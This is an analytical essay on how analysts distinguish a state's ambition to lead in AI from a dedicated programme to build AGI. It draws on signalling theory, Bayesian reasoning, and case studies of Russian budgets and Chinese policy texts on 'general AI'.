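# Inferring State Intentions in the AI Race: How Analysts Tell an Ambition to Lead from a Programme to Build General AI

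## What separates wanting to lead in AI from running a programme to build AGI?

Inferring state intentions in artificial intelligence (AI) means judging what a government is trying to achieve from what it writes, buys, builds and does. Many governments say they want to lead in AI, but they can mean very different things by it. One may want its hospitals, factories and ministries to use more software, while another may be running an expensive and perhaps secret effort to build a machine that can do most of the mental work people do.

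### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, which is close to the wording in the Brookings commentary *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires performance at least as good as that of the most competent humans, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of frogs or fieldmice.

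Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. It is the largest expense in the field. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. Diffusion is the spread of existing AI through an economy, government and armed forces. A country can do much of this with models that others built.

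A state's intention is what it is trying to do, and its capability is what it could do with its chips, engineers, electricity and money. A state can have one without the other. A poor state may want AGI but have no means of building it, and a rich one may own the chips but use them to run chatbots and sort parcels. For this reason, an April 2025 debate essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk on whether China is racing to AGI considered only China's intent and not whether it could succeed.

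### A ladder of aims

Between "use more AI" and "dominate the world with it" lie several distinct aims, and each calls for its own test.

| Aim | What the state wants | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Existing AI throughout the economy, government and armed forces | Would older or foreign models do, so long as people use them? |
| Leadership in the industry | First or near-first rank in firms, markets and exports | Does the government measure success by rank and market share? |
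| Parity at the research frontier | Domestic models as good as the best abroad | Does it pay to train new frontier models even where cheaper ones would serve users? |
| Fast following | To copy and apply a rival's breakthrough quickly | Has it chosen to accept a lag while building the means to catch up? |
| State AGI programme | AGI itself | Does the effort have an explicit goal, dedicated resources, central authority and priority? |
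| Bid for a decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough to dominate all rivals | Does it also plan to keep the lead and use it against them? |

The order is rough, and a state can be on several rungs at once. A fast follower may well spend less on research than a state that wants parity, but it ranks higher here because its plans depend on a breakthrough that has not yet happened.

Fast following is also the easiest rung to misread. American laboratories have accused Chinese ones of large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one, and Brookings thinks this explains part, though probably not all, of how Chinese firms keep up with less compute. But distillation saves a firm money, so it is poor evidence that anyone in government has decided to let the Americans go first. A lag by itself may only reflect a shortage of chips.

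The top two rungs, building AGI and seeking dominance, also need separating. A state might want AGI for economic growth or medicine and have no plan to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, adopt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, an edge sufficient for "complete world domination", and question whether AGI would deliver one. An AGI programme would therefore raise the probability that a state is seeking dominance, but wouldn't establish it.

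### What makes it a race

Racing means speeding up development, and accepting extra cost or risk, to reach a defined goal before a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state as racing to AGI only if the wish to get there faster than others is the main driver of its decisions about frontier AI. They conclude that such a state avoids rules that would slow its own laboratories and tries to slow its competitors'.

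They also insist that a race must have a finishing point. There is no GDP race, they argue, because countries can compete over growth forever without anyone winning. They propose that an AI race ends when one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, because the others could not then catch up. If AI never gives any country such an advantage, the country that comes second this year may come first in three years, and "race" is just a loose word for competition.

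The term "AGI" is less precise than its frequent use in speeches suggests, and a minister who promises it without choosing a definition has not specified a goal. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. However, the systems that researchers tested in 2025 did not meet the well-educated-adult standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims about AGI, explains that this standard requires parity across the whole range of human abilities, and that the systems were strong on knowledge but badly deficient in storing long-term memories, among other things. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the standard altogether, arguing in part that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, uses a commercial definition,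 quoted by ChinaTalk, under which AGI performs more than 80% of human capabilities.

A race also needs "at least two competitors trying to win", according to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The same passage describes the actual race to AGI as one between companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. Specialists have not agreed on how to define the contest between states. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lets each contributor define the race, and cites a separate article that counts five races between the United States and China alone.

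### Four conditions, three cases

A state AGI programme must meet four conditions. It needs an explicit goal, which means someone in authority has decided that the aim is AGI and roughly what would count as reaching it. It needs dedicated money, compute and people that officials cannot divert to other uses, such as hospital software. It needs a central office with the authority to overrule ministries and suppliers. Finally, it needs priority, so that AGI usually comes first when it competes with other aims for chips, electricity or talent. A general ambition to lead in AI tends to fail this last condition, because a government can prioritise only a few of the goals it announces.

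The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, meets all four. The goal was a working weapon, and a test explosion could show whether the builders had reached it. The government spent about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed more than 100,000 people, many of them at sites built for the project. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the project from September 1942 and could claim top priority for scarce materials.

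The Manhattan Project also shows why the conditions should not be applied too literally. Washington kept the bomb secret, so an "explicit" goal has to mean one that is explicit within the state, and public silence is weak evidence that no programme exists. Private firms such as DuPont built and ran much of the plant, so a state programme can involve companies. Whether a programme belongs to the state depends on who set the goal and who could compel the other participants. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum), so its members evidently believed the country did not have one.

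Vladimir Putin made his best-known remark on AI in September 2017, when he said in a "science lesson" for the start of the Russian school year that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Some outlets reported this as a plan for conquest. As Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, Putin also called a monopoly on the technology strongly undesirable and promised that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how as it shares nuclear technology. The remark expresses a belief about the stakes, and someone who holds it could build AGI, try to stop others from building it, or ask them to share.

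Russia's budget does not look like that of an AGI programme. *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%* (2026), in the Moscow business daily Vedomosti, reports that the draft budget for 2027 gives the federal AI project 8.6 billion roubles, which the government proposes to raise to 13.6 billion. At about 82 roubles to the dollar, the rate implied in WAM's *Services in AI sphere in Russia reached $450.7 mn in 2025* (2026), that is a rise from roughly $105 million to $166 million. Cooper's *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (2026) puts military spending in 2025 at about 16 trillion roubles. The years differ, and the AI project is a single budget line that may not include military AI, but military spending is more than a thousand times larger, which leaves little doubt that it has priority.

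Wider measures of Russian AI spending give larger sums but support the same conclusion. Russian companies and public bodies spent 176.1 billion roubles (about $2.1 billion) in 2025 on diffusion, meaning the adoption and use of AI, according to figures in CNews' *Исследование* (2026). Banks and insurers accounted for most of the growth. For AI hardware, bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) puts the combined budget of all Russian buyers at $1.5–2.5 billion, compared with capital spending of at least $635 billion by four American firms. It gives no source for the Russian figure, but even an error of several times would not change the comparison much.

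Russia's low spending might reflect inability. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek outlet To Vima describes how war and sanctions derailed a once lofty ambition, with imports of advanced AI chips down 84% from before the war. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames older weaknesses, such as insecure property rights and courts that are not independent. Both explanations concern capability, not what Putin wanted in 2017. The military budget is better evidence of intention because it shows how the state chose to spend money it did have.

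Central authority is the one condition Russia partly meets. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential AI commission whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB security service, according to Infobae's *Putin nombró al jefe del FSB, al ministro de Defensa* (2026). Its remit covers computing capacity and foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications), but its main task is getting AI into the economy and public administration. By November Putin had dropped the old line, telling a Moscow conference that the newest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority and that Russia would aim for wide adoption and its own "sovereign" models, according to TASS's summary, *President Putin’s key statements at AI Journey conference*. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that he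 also warned that the most advanced models need "huge new investments" with no assured commercial return. Both outlets are state media, and Putin may be presenting a constraint as a choice. Still, the speech is consistent with CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which reports that Russian developers adapt openly available Western and Chinese models for government and military use and do not compete at the frontier. Russia belongs on the ladder's lowest rung, with a wish for independence from foreign suppliers.

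A strategy that names a target year is harder to classify, because a deadline looks like commitment. In 2017, for instance, China's State Council declared that the country should be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. "Primary centre" is a rank, which a country could achieve without AGI if its rivals had none either, and could miss even after building AGI if someone else built it first. Russia's strategy aims for AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles to national output by 2030, which is a target for diffusion. An analyst who finds a target year should therefore check what the target measures, and then look for funding. A strategy of this kind meets the condition of an explicit goal only if the goal is AGI, and the date does not establish the other three conditions.

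### Whose intention?

The discussion so far has treated the state as a single actor. ChinaTalk's essay concludes that its own question, whether China is racing, is flawed because it "assumes a monolith where none exists". Some company founders there dream of AGI, policymakers mostly want practical results, and investors waver. Provincial and city governments announce AGI initiatives whose details concern healthcare and traffic.

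Russia is a smaller example. Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs a parliamentary committee on information policy, said in 2026 that three countries are in the AI race: China, the United States and Russia. Herman Gref, whose state-owned bank Sber leads Russia's AI work, had said in 2025 that most of the country's industries were "millions of light years away from AI". An analyst could reach very different conclusions about Russian intentions depending on which statement they quoted. Rendall and colleagues observe a similar split in American policy, with the government talking of winning while it loosens controls on selling advanced chips to China.

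Analysts can weigh a statement by what the speaker controls. A parliamentarian controls very little, while a finance ministry controls budgets and a leader can settle disputes between the two. A company's aim to build AGI is the company's alone until the state funds it for that purpose, directs it, or gives it priority access to scarce resources. Otherwise, the government may be content to host firms whose ambitions it does not share, taxing and regulating them like any others.

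Several decisions depend on judging this correctly. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing partly assumes that a rival is racing too, or soon will be. If China mainly wants diffusion, the United States has less reason to cut safety work for speed and more room to negotiate over it. If China has a real AGI programme, export controls on chips, protection of laboratories against espionage and a larger American effort all become easier to justify. The judgement also affects whether a frightened government would consider sabotage or force. Rendall and colleagues, who think China does not yet appear bent on racing, warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it already has.

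## How can one state learn what another intends?

A government cannot find out whether a rival is building AGI just by asking, because the rival would deny it whether or not it had a secret programme. Scholars of international relations have worked on this problem since the early Cold War, and much of their vocabulary comes from Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University.

### Signals and indices

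In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis divided the evidence about a state's aims into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act that a state uses to convey a message, and dishonest states can send signals as easily as honest ones. An index is evidence that observers believe is tied to the state's real aims or capabilities, and therefore hard to fake. Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes indices as too costly to counterfeit or too much a part of what the actor is. A minister's speech about leading the world in AI is a signal. A data centre's electricity use is an index, because nobody can train a large model without electricity. But it shows only that someone is computing a great deal, not what they are computing.

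Whether something counts as an index depends on the observer's theory of how states work. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses the example of social unrest. An official who believes that governments start wars to distract an angry public will treat unrest in a rival country as a reliable warning of aggression, since few governments would stage it for show. A colleague who rejects that theory will not see it as a warning. Similarly, the absence of an enormous concentration of compute will reassure an observer who thinks AGI requires one, but not an observer who expects AGI to come from algorithms that need less compute.

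Snyder notes that scholars now usually speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead. These terms don't match the older ones perfectly, because an index, unlike a costly signal, need not have a sender. A leaked budget can be excellent evidence even though nobody meant it as a signal.

### Putting numbers on evidence

Bayes' rule gives the difference between good and bad evidence a numerical form. In terms of odds, it is:

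odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the state has an AGI programme divided by the probability of seeing it if the state has none.

In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has an AGI programme, and then its president pledges to lead the world in AI. The probability of such a pledge is 0.95 if the country has a programme and 0.90 if it doesn't, since the pledge pleases voters and investors either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.26. The pledge therefore raises the analyst's estimate only slightly, to about 21%.

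Suppose instead that the country pools the nation's chips in a single project. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.60 if there is a programme and 0.05 if there is not, because taking chips away from every bank, hospital and factory would be a very large sacrifice to make for prestige. The likelihood ratio is now 12, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 3 and the probability to 75%.

The table repeats these two cases and varies the assumptions. All the numbers are invented, and each row starts from 20%.

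| What the analyst observes | Probability with a programme | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge to lead | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| The same pledge, if real programmes tend to keep quiet | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 14% |
| Pooled chips | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 75% |
| Pooled chips in a country that is short of them | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 33% |
| No pooling, where the analyst would see any | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 10% |

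The column for "without one" matters a great deal, because a state that merely wants to lead does many of the same things as a state with an AGI programme. An analyst who asks only whether the evidence fits an AGI programme will therefore overrate nearly all of it. Pooling, for example, is strong evidence only if the state has no innocent reason to do it, and a shortage of chips is one such reason.

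Analysts can also overestimate by counting the same evidence repeatedly. If the president gives the same speech ten times and the analyst multiplies by 1.06 each time, the estimate rises to about 30%, although nothing new has happened. The ten speeches repeat one decision, so they should count once.

Analysts who start with different estimates will also keep disagreeing for a while, though the pooling should move them in the same direction. Someone who began at 5% should now be at about 39%, and someone who began at 50% at about 92%.

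### Signals that cost something

To be believed, a state has to do something that a state with different aims would avoid. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in the 1950s that states could make their threats credible by tying their own hands, as Reiter recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025). Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, models two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that would hurt them to break, for instance because voters would punish them for backing down. They sink costs when they pay in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. In the model's equilibria, where neither side could do better by changing its own strategy, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

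Signals that only sink costs or only tie hands are rare. Slantchev argues that military moves do both. Mobilisation is expensive, but it also improves a state's chances of winning, which makes backing down less attractive.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it. This gives four types, two of which Fearon had already described. Quek adds instalment costs, which the sender will incur in the future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs now but can recover by keeping the promise. Instalment costs can be large. Quek puts the cost of running one American nuclear base abroad at about $260 million a year, compared with $384 million in total for building the specialised storage at existing airbases.

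Quek also ran experiments on how people judge the four types. With sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a signal was more believable than a costless one only when the cost was high. With reducible costs, even a low cost made a signal more believable. The experiments tested what persuades people, not what should persuade them.

Even statements that require no sacrifice to make can sometimes reveal a state's intentions. As Trager explains in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threat may damage relations well beyond the issue in dispute, so a state that doesn't much care about the issue has a reason not to make one. A public promise to build AGI might be informative in the same way if it provoked rivals into cutting off chips, because only a government that really wanted AGI would then risk making it. However, a government that wanted AGI badly enough would also see the advantage of keeping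 its plans secret.

Fearon wrote mostly about threats. Andrew Kydd took up the opposite problem of how a state that wants only security can prove it. His answer, in "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing" (1997) and *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), is a gesture that only such a state would find worth making. The peaceful state must lose less by making it than it gains from being trusted, while an aggressor must lose more than it would gain from deceiving everyone.

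Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a peaceful state gains 10 from being trusted and loses 4 by scrapping its attack bridges. An aggressor would gain 15 by convincing its neighbour that it is peaceful, but it would lose 20 by scrapping its bridges because it needs them for its invasion. The peaceful state therefore scraps its bridges and the aggressor keeps them, so the neighbour can tell which is which. But if the gain from deception rises from 15 to 100, the aggressor will scrap its bridges too, and the neighbour can no longer tell the two apart.

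### The security dilemma

Peaceful states need such gestures because much of what they do for their own safety looks threatening to others. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the dilemma as a situation in which many of the means a state uses to become safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any navy of that size could also seize German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended. The British saw clearly that a larger German fleet would threaten them, but often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

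Fear can also lead a state to overlook options. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, but did not mention the option of neither building one.

According to Jervis, the dilemma nearly disappears if states can protect themselves with weapons that are useless for attack and visibly different from offensive ones. Peaceful states can then recognise each other, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons. Observers already reason this way. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what further weapons could be for.

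Jervis points out limits to this method. An aggressor also needs defences to guard one border while it attacks across another, and Hitler built a line of forts just as the French did. A peaceful state may want offensive weapons to retake lost ground or to honour a promise to an ally. The method is harder to apply to AI because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, as Vaynman and Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Jervis notes that a railway with no commercial value alarms the neighbours because its only possible purpose is military, but a cluster of AI chips nearly always has some commercial value, so its purpose is harder to infer.

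How long a state can wait for better evidence depends on how much harm a mistake would do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. Americans had a similar argument about whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's lead was big enough to withstand a Soviet success, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. Two governments may therefore agree that a rival has a 21% chance of running an AGI programme and still respond very differently.

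### Can states read intentions at all?

Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that great powers can never be confident about each other's intentions. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a policy brief he based on the article, considers each possible source of evidence and rejects them all. Kydd and Charles Glaser were among those who replied to him in *Correspondence* (2015). Both think that states can learn something from each other's conduct.

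Rosato begins with secrecy. Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and even in a democracy they can lie about them. His opponents accept this, which is why they turn to indirect evidence. An AGI programme is harder to hide than a war plan because it needs electricity, chips and a great many staff. But leaders could still keep secret what they would do with AGI once they had it.

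He then rejects inferences from a state's character. Scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination, and knowing the answer might not help, since a state can decide that eliminating its rivals is the surest route to security. He adds that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. Kydd puts more trust in democracy, because open debate lets outsiders watch a policy take shape. These claims are compatible, since openness could well help a foreign analyst find out whether a democracy is funding an AGI programme, even if democracies fight as often as other states.

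The two sides contradict each other most directly over weapons. Glaser argues that an arms build-up can reveal that a state wants more than security, and that verified limits on offensive weapons can reassure other states. Rosato replies that great powers rarely disarm significantly, and that states at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis accepts that delegates to the conferences of that period found no general definition, but reports that most nations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. This gives Glaser some support, because his argument needs only a few clear cases, but it helps him little when the technology is AI.

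Rosato and Kydd disagree less about institutions than they appear to. Rosato observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations did not require members to renounce force explicitly and did not allow penalties against those who broke the rules, so joining them proved little about a state's intentions. Kydd's logic leads to the same conclusion, since a gesture that an aggressor can make without sacrificing anything cannot show which states are aggressors. They differ over whether a better-designed institution could reveal more.

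Rosato argues that past conduct is a guide to intentions only while the leader, the goals and the circumstances all stay the same, which they seldom do. Other scholars think past conduct is more informative than speeches. In August 2026, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues disputed an article on China's aims in letters to the journal that had published Rosato. One letter included the objection that the article inferred continuity from official statements and overlooked clashes with neighbours.

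His argument is hardest to answer when it concerns future intentions. A leader can change their mind or lose office, and Jervis had conceded in 1978 that no government can bind its successors. Jervis also gives the best reply, which is that a state does not have to know what its neighbour will want in ten years if hostile preparations take time and it can see them as they happen. For AI, the strength of this reply depends on how much warning a state would get. A rival that already owned a large stock of chips for commercial purposes could redirect them faster than a navy can build battleships.

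Much of the dispute depends on what "confident" means. If it means nearly certain, Rosato is probably right that states will not be confident about each other's intentions. In the invented example, the analyst who saw the chips pooled still had a one in four chance of being wrong, but a government could reasonably act on the difference between 20% and 75%. Rosato's further argument, that uncertainty makes a US–China conflict "virtually inevitable", is much weaker, because it assumes that uncertain states will prepare for the worst. His book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) defends this argument with history, and finds mistrust and a struggle for advantage even in supposedly trusting relationships, such as that between the Soviet Union and the United States at the end of the Cold War. Kydd regards the same period as his best evidence, because Mikhail Gorbachev's troop cuts and withdrawal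 from Afghanistan were concessions that an expansionist would have avoided.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Yarhi-Milo investigated what evidence governments actually use to judge each other's intentions. She examined three cases: British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews.

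She tested three explanations. The first is that observers rely on an adversary's costly actions, such as invasions and treaties. The second is that they rely on the size of its armed forces. The third is that they attend selectively, with leaders trusting vivid personal impressions and their own theories, and agencies trusting whatever they have most practice measuring. For each case she checked whether opinions changed when the explanation predicted, and then whether the reason recorded in the documents was the predicted kind of evidence.

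The selective attention explanation fitted best. Leaders drew heavily on private meetings, including the other side's tone of voice and mood. Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's personal assurances, and Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev did much to change his view of Soviet aims. Intelligence agencies instead counted weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin, who also reasoned from military readiness, correctly expected war in the autumn of 1939.

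Costly actions did change some minds, including Carter's after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, continued to think the Soviets were merely opportunists, and Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still thought they were expansionists despite Gorbachev's concessions. As Yarhi-Milo points out, Bayesian observers would not behave this way. They may start from different beliefs, but evidence against those beliefs should at least make them less sure.

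She also found a circular argument in the American intelligence estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, and then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. An analyst of AI could easily make the same mistake by assuming a secret AGI programme to estimate a rival's hidden compute, and then citing that compute as evidence of the programme.

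The study does not show which method works better, because Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not ask whether the observers were correct. All three cases also involve democracies judging dictatorships. In Britain, the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, which partly explains why the Chiefs of Staff wrote so little about anything except arms. Still, the findings give reason to expect a president to form a view of China's AI plans at a summit while the agencies form theirs by counting chips.

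### Costly signals about AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four types of costly signal to AI.

| Type | How the sender pays | Examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only for breaking the commitment | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models |
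| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | Licensing rules for algorithms, large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools to account for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover the money | Investment in more interpretable models, meaning ones whose workings people can inspect |

Most of these would tell an observer how seriously a state takes safety or openness, which is mainly what CSET has in mind. They would be less useful for distinguishing a state that wants AGI from one that wants a strong AI industry, since either might build a testing facility. Chip accounting comes closest to doing this, because it could show whether one project was using most of the compute. Ordinary AI spending is a weaker sunk cost than it looks, because a data centre built for a failed AGI project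 can still run chatbots.

CSET studied signalling about military AI and autonomy, "democratic AI", and private companies' release of large language models. Democratic AI was the American government's promise to build human rights, civil liberties and privacy into the technology. The promise risked a breach with partners who did not share those values and exposed the United States to charges of hypocrisy, consequences the government may not have wanted. An observer who treats any harm a signal does to its sender as proof of commitment would read too much into harm the sender failed to foresee.

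*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether costly signals could work when the prize is a decisive strategic advantage. It considers how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two difficulties. The first is the power shift. Breaking a promise might badly hurt a country today but do it little harm once AI has made it far richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could keep its promise until then and break it afterwards. This is the attack-bridge example with the prize raised to 100. The second is the type shift. Signalling models usually assume that a state's aims stay fixed, but governments change, and power may change what leaders want.

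The paper does not conclude that signalling is hopeless. A rival that doubts whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the United States will get it, needs less reassurance than one that is certain of both. Even so, because of these difficulties, a state's present conduct may be good evidence of whether it is building AGI now, but much weaker evidence of what it would do after succeeding.

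Private firms make a state's intentions harder to infer because they build much of the technology and make many of the public statements about it. CSET warns that their interests may differ from those of their home governments and that they may weigh costs differently. When the head of a laboratory promises AGI within a few years, the promise attracts investors and engineers, and he would probably make it whether or not his government had a programme. The promise is therefore weak evidence about the state's intentions, with a likelihood ratio close to one.

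Foreign observers may not distinguish a company's abilities from those of its government. Research quoted by Patell and Guest found that after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A denial from Washington would be as easy to make as any other statement. CSET's summary of its brief recommends pairing public and private messages, which can strengthen a signal. But if a government and a laboratory said the same thing, a suspicious rival would also have one more reason to think that they were running a programme together.

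## What do China's official texts say about general AI?

Specialists have drawn opposite conclusions from the Chinese state's many publications on AI. In April 2025, ChinaTalk found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon. Six months later, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) called AGI a top priority of the Communist Party's technology planning. Both analyses drew on many of the same documents. They disagree partly because one Chinese phrase has two meanings, and partly because they give different weight to different kinds of text.

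### How specialists read a policy text

A specialist first checks who issued a text, because that determines who has to obey it. The Party's Politburo, a body of 24 senior leaders, sets the direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into plans, and ministries and local governments turn those into tasks and grants. The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017 and, in a covering notice, told every province and ministry to carry it out conscientiously. Officials don't have to follow a newspaper commentary, though they may read it for clues to what leaders want.

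The public often sees only a summary of what leaders said. Xi Jinping led a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, and according to DigiChina's *Forum*, the fullest public account of it is a report by the state news agency, Xinhua. Analysts who count how often Xi used a word in that session can therefore count only the uses that Xinhua included.

Specialists then look at what follows a big announcement. According to ChinaTalk, state media usually clarify it. The ministries' follow-up documents show how officials interpreted it, and budgets show how much it mattered to them.

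The audience also affects how literally to take a text. Experts lecture the leaders at Politburo study sessions, but the sessions also send signals to lower officials, according to the scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). A speech to an international conference is partly meant for foreigners.

| Kind of text | Example | Who has to act on it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
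| Politburo summary | The sentence on general AI, April 2023 | No one in particular | The leaders' general direction |
| State Council plan | The 2017 plan, "AI+" in 2025 | Provinces and ministries | How the state measures success |
| Ministry funding call | The general AI tasks of August 2023 | Applicants and the officials who recommend them | What a slogan means in practice |
| Safety framework | The cyberspace regulator's, 2024 to 2026 | AI developers | What regulators fear |
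| Signed article | State security minister Chen Yixin's, September 2026 | No one | The views of the author or the author's office |

### One sentence from the Politburo

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. Irene and Westgarth quote Xinhua's summary of the meeting in English in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*. The summary covers electric cars, charging stations and power grids before AI. In one sentence on AI, the Politburo asks officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, foster innovation and guard against risks. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, no earlier summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted 通用人工智能.

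*Tongyong* (通用) means general or general-purpose, and *rengong zhineng* (人工智能) means AI. Heide explains that translators translate the full phrase as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. In the South China Morning Post, Jiang and Feng chose AGI and described it as a more powerful version of current AI. Someone who read only their article could reasonably conclude that China's leaders had endorsed AGI. "General AI" is a safer translation because it leaves the meaning open.

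Chinese institutions use "general AI" to mean both a distant goal and products that already exist. Irene and Westgarth report that in 2019 the state prosecution service's newspaper discussed who would be criminally responsible for the acts of general AI robots, a question that makes sense only for very independent machines. *工业大模型技术应用与发展报告1.0* (2023), a report on AI in industry led by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, defines general AI as the ultimate goal of AI development and describes large models as still lacking full reasoning and understanding. But slides from CCID (2025), another institute under the same ministry, measure the general AI industry by the market for language models, so CCID must mean existing products. The slides put that market at about $1.6 billion in the starting year of their forecast. The state-run Economic Daily's definition, which Heide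 quotes, falls in between. It requires universality, autonomy, creativity and an ability to learn, but does not mention human-level performance.

The Politburo's sentence alone should therefore change an analyst's estimate very little. Leaders who had decided to build AGI might well have used this phrase, but so might leaders who had just seen ChatGPT and wanted Chinese companies to catch up. ChinaTalk's debate essay counters that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI too, because so many people were talking about AGI that spring. They may have, but that wouldn't show that they had decided to build it. "Attach importance to" is also a mild instruction, and the sentence sets no target, names no agency and provides no money.

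### How officials interpreted it

Beijing's city government acted first, publishing measures to promote general AI within weeks. It planned to pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and a local supercomputing centre, subsidise it, and apparently give the city's large-model developers priority access. Heide also found support for research on reasoning, AI agents and "intent alignment" (getting AI to do what people intend). Johnson quotes a call to explore "new paths" to general AI through robotics and brain-inspired systems. Here "general AI" probably does mean something close to AGI, since the city would not need new paths to something its companies already sell. However, the same measures would apply general AI to medicine, finance and self-driving cars, and a city cannot commit the whole country.

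People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, then explained the phrase. ChinaTalk describes an article that referred directly to the Politburo meeting and contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks, which it described as still in their early stages. The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) covers a June commentary that listed office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting as uses. These explanations carry some authority and favour the more modest meaning, but they do not settle the matter. AGI would also be useful for office work, and the newspaper's writers may not have known what leaders discussed in private.

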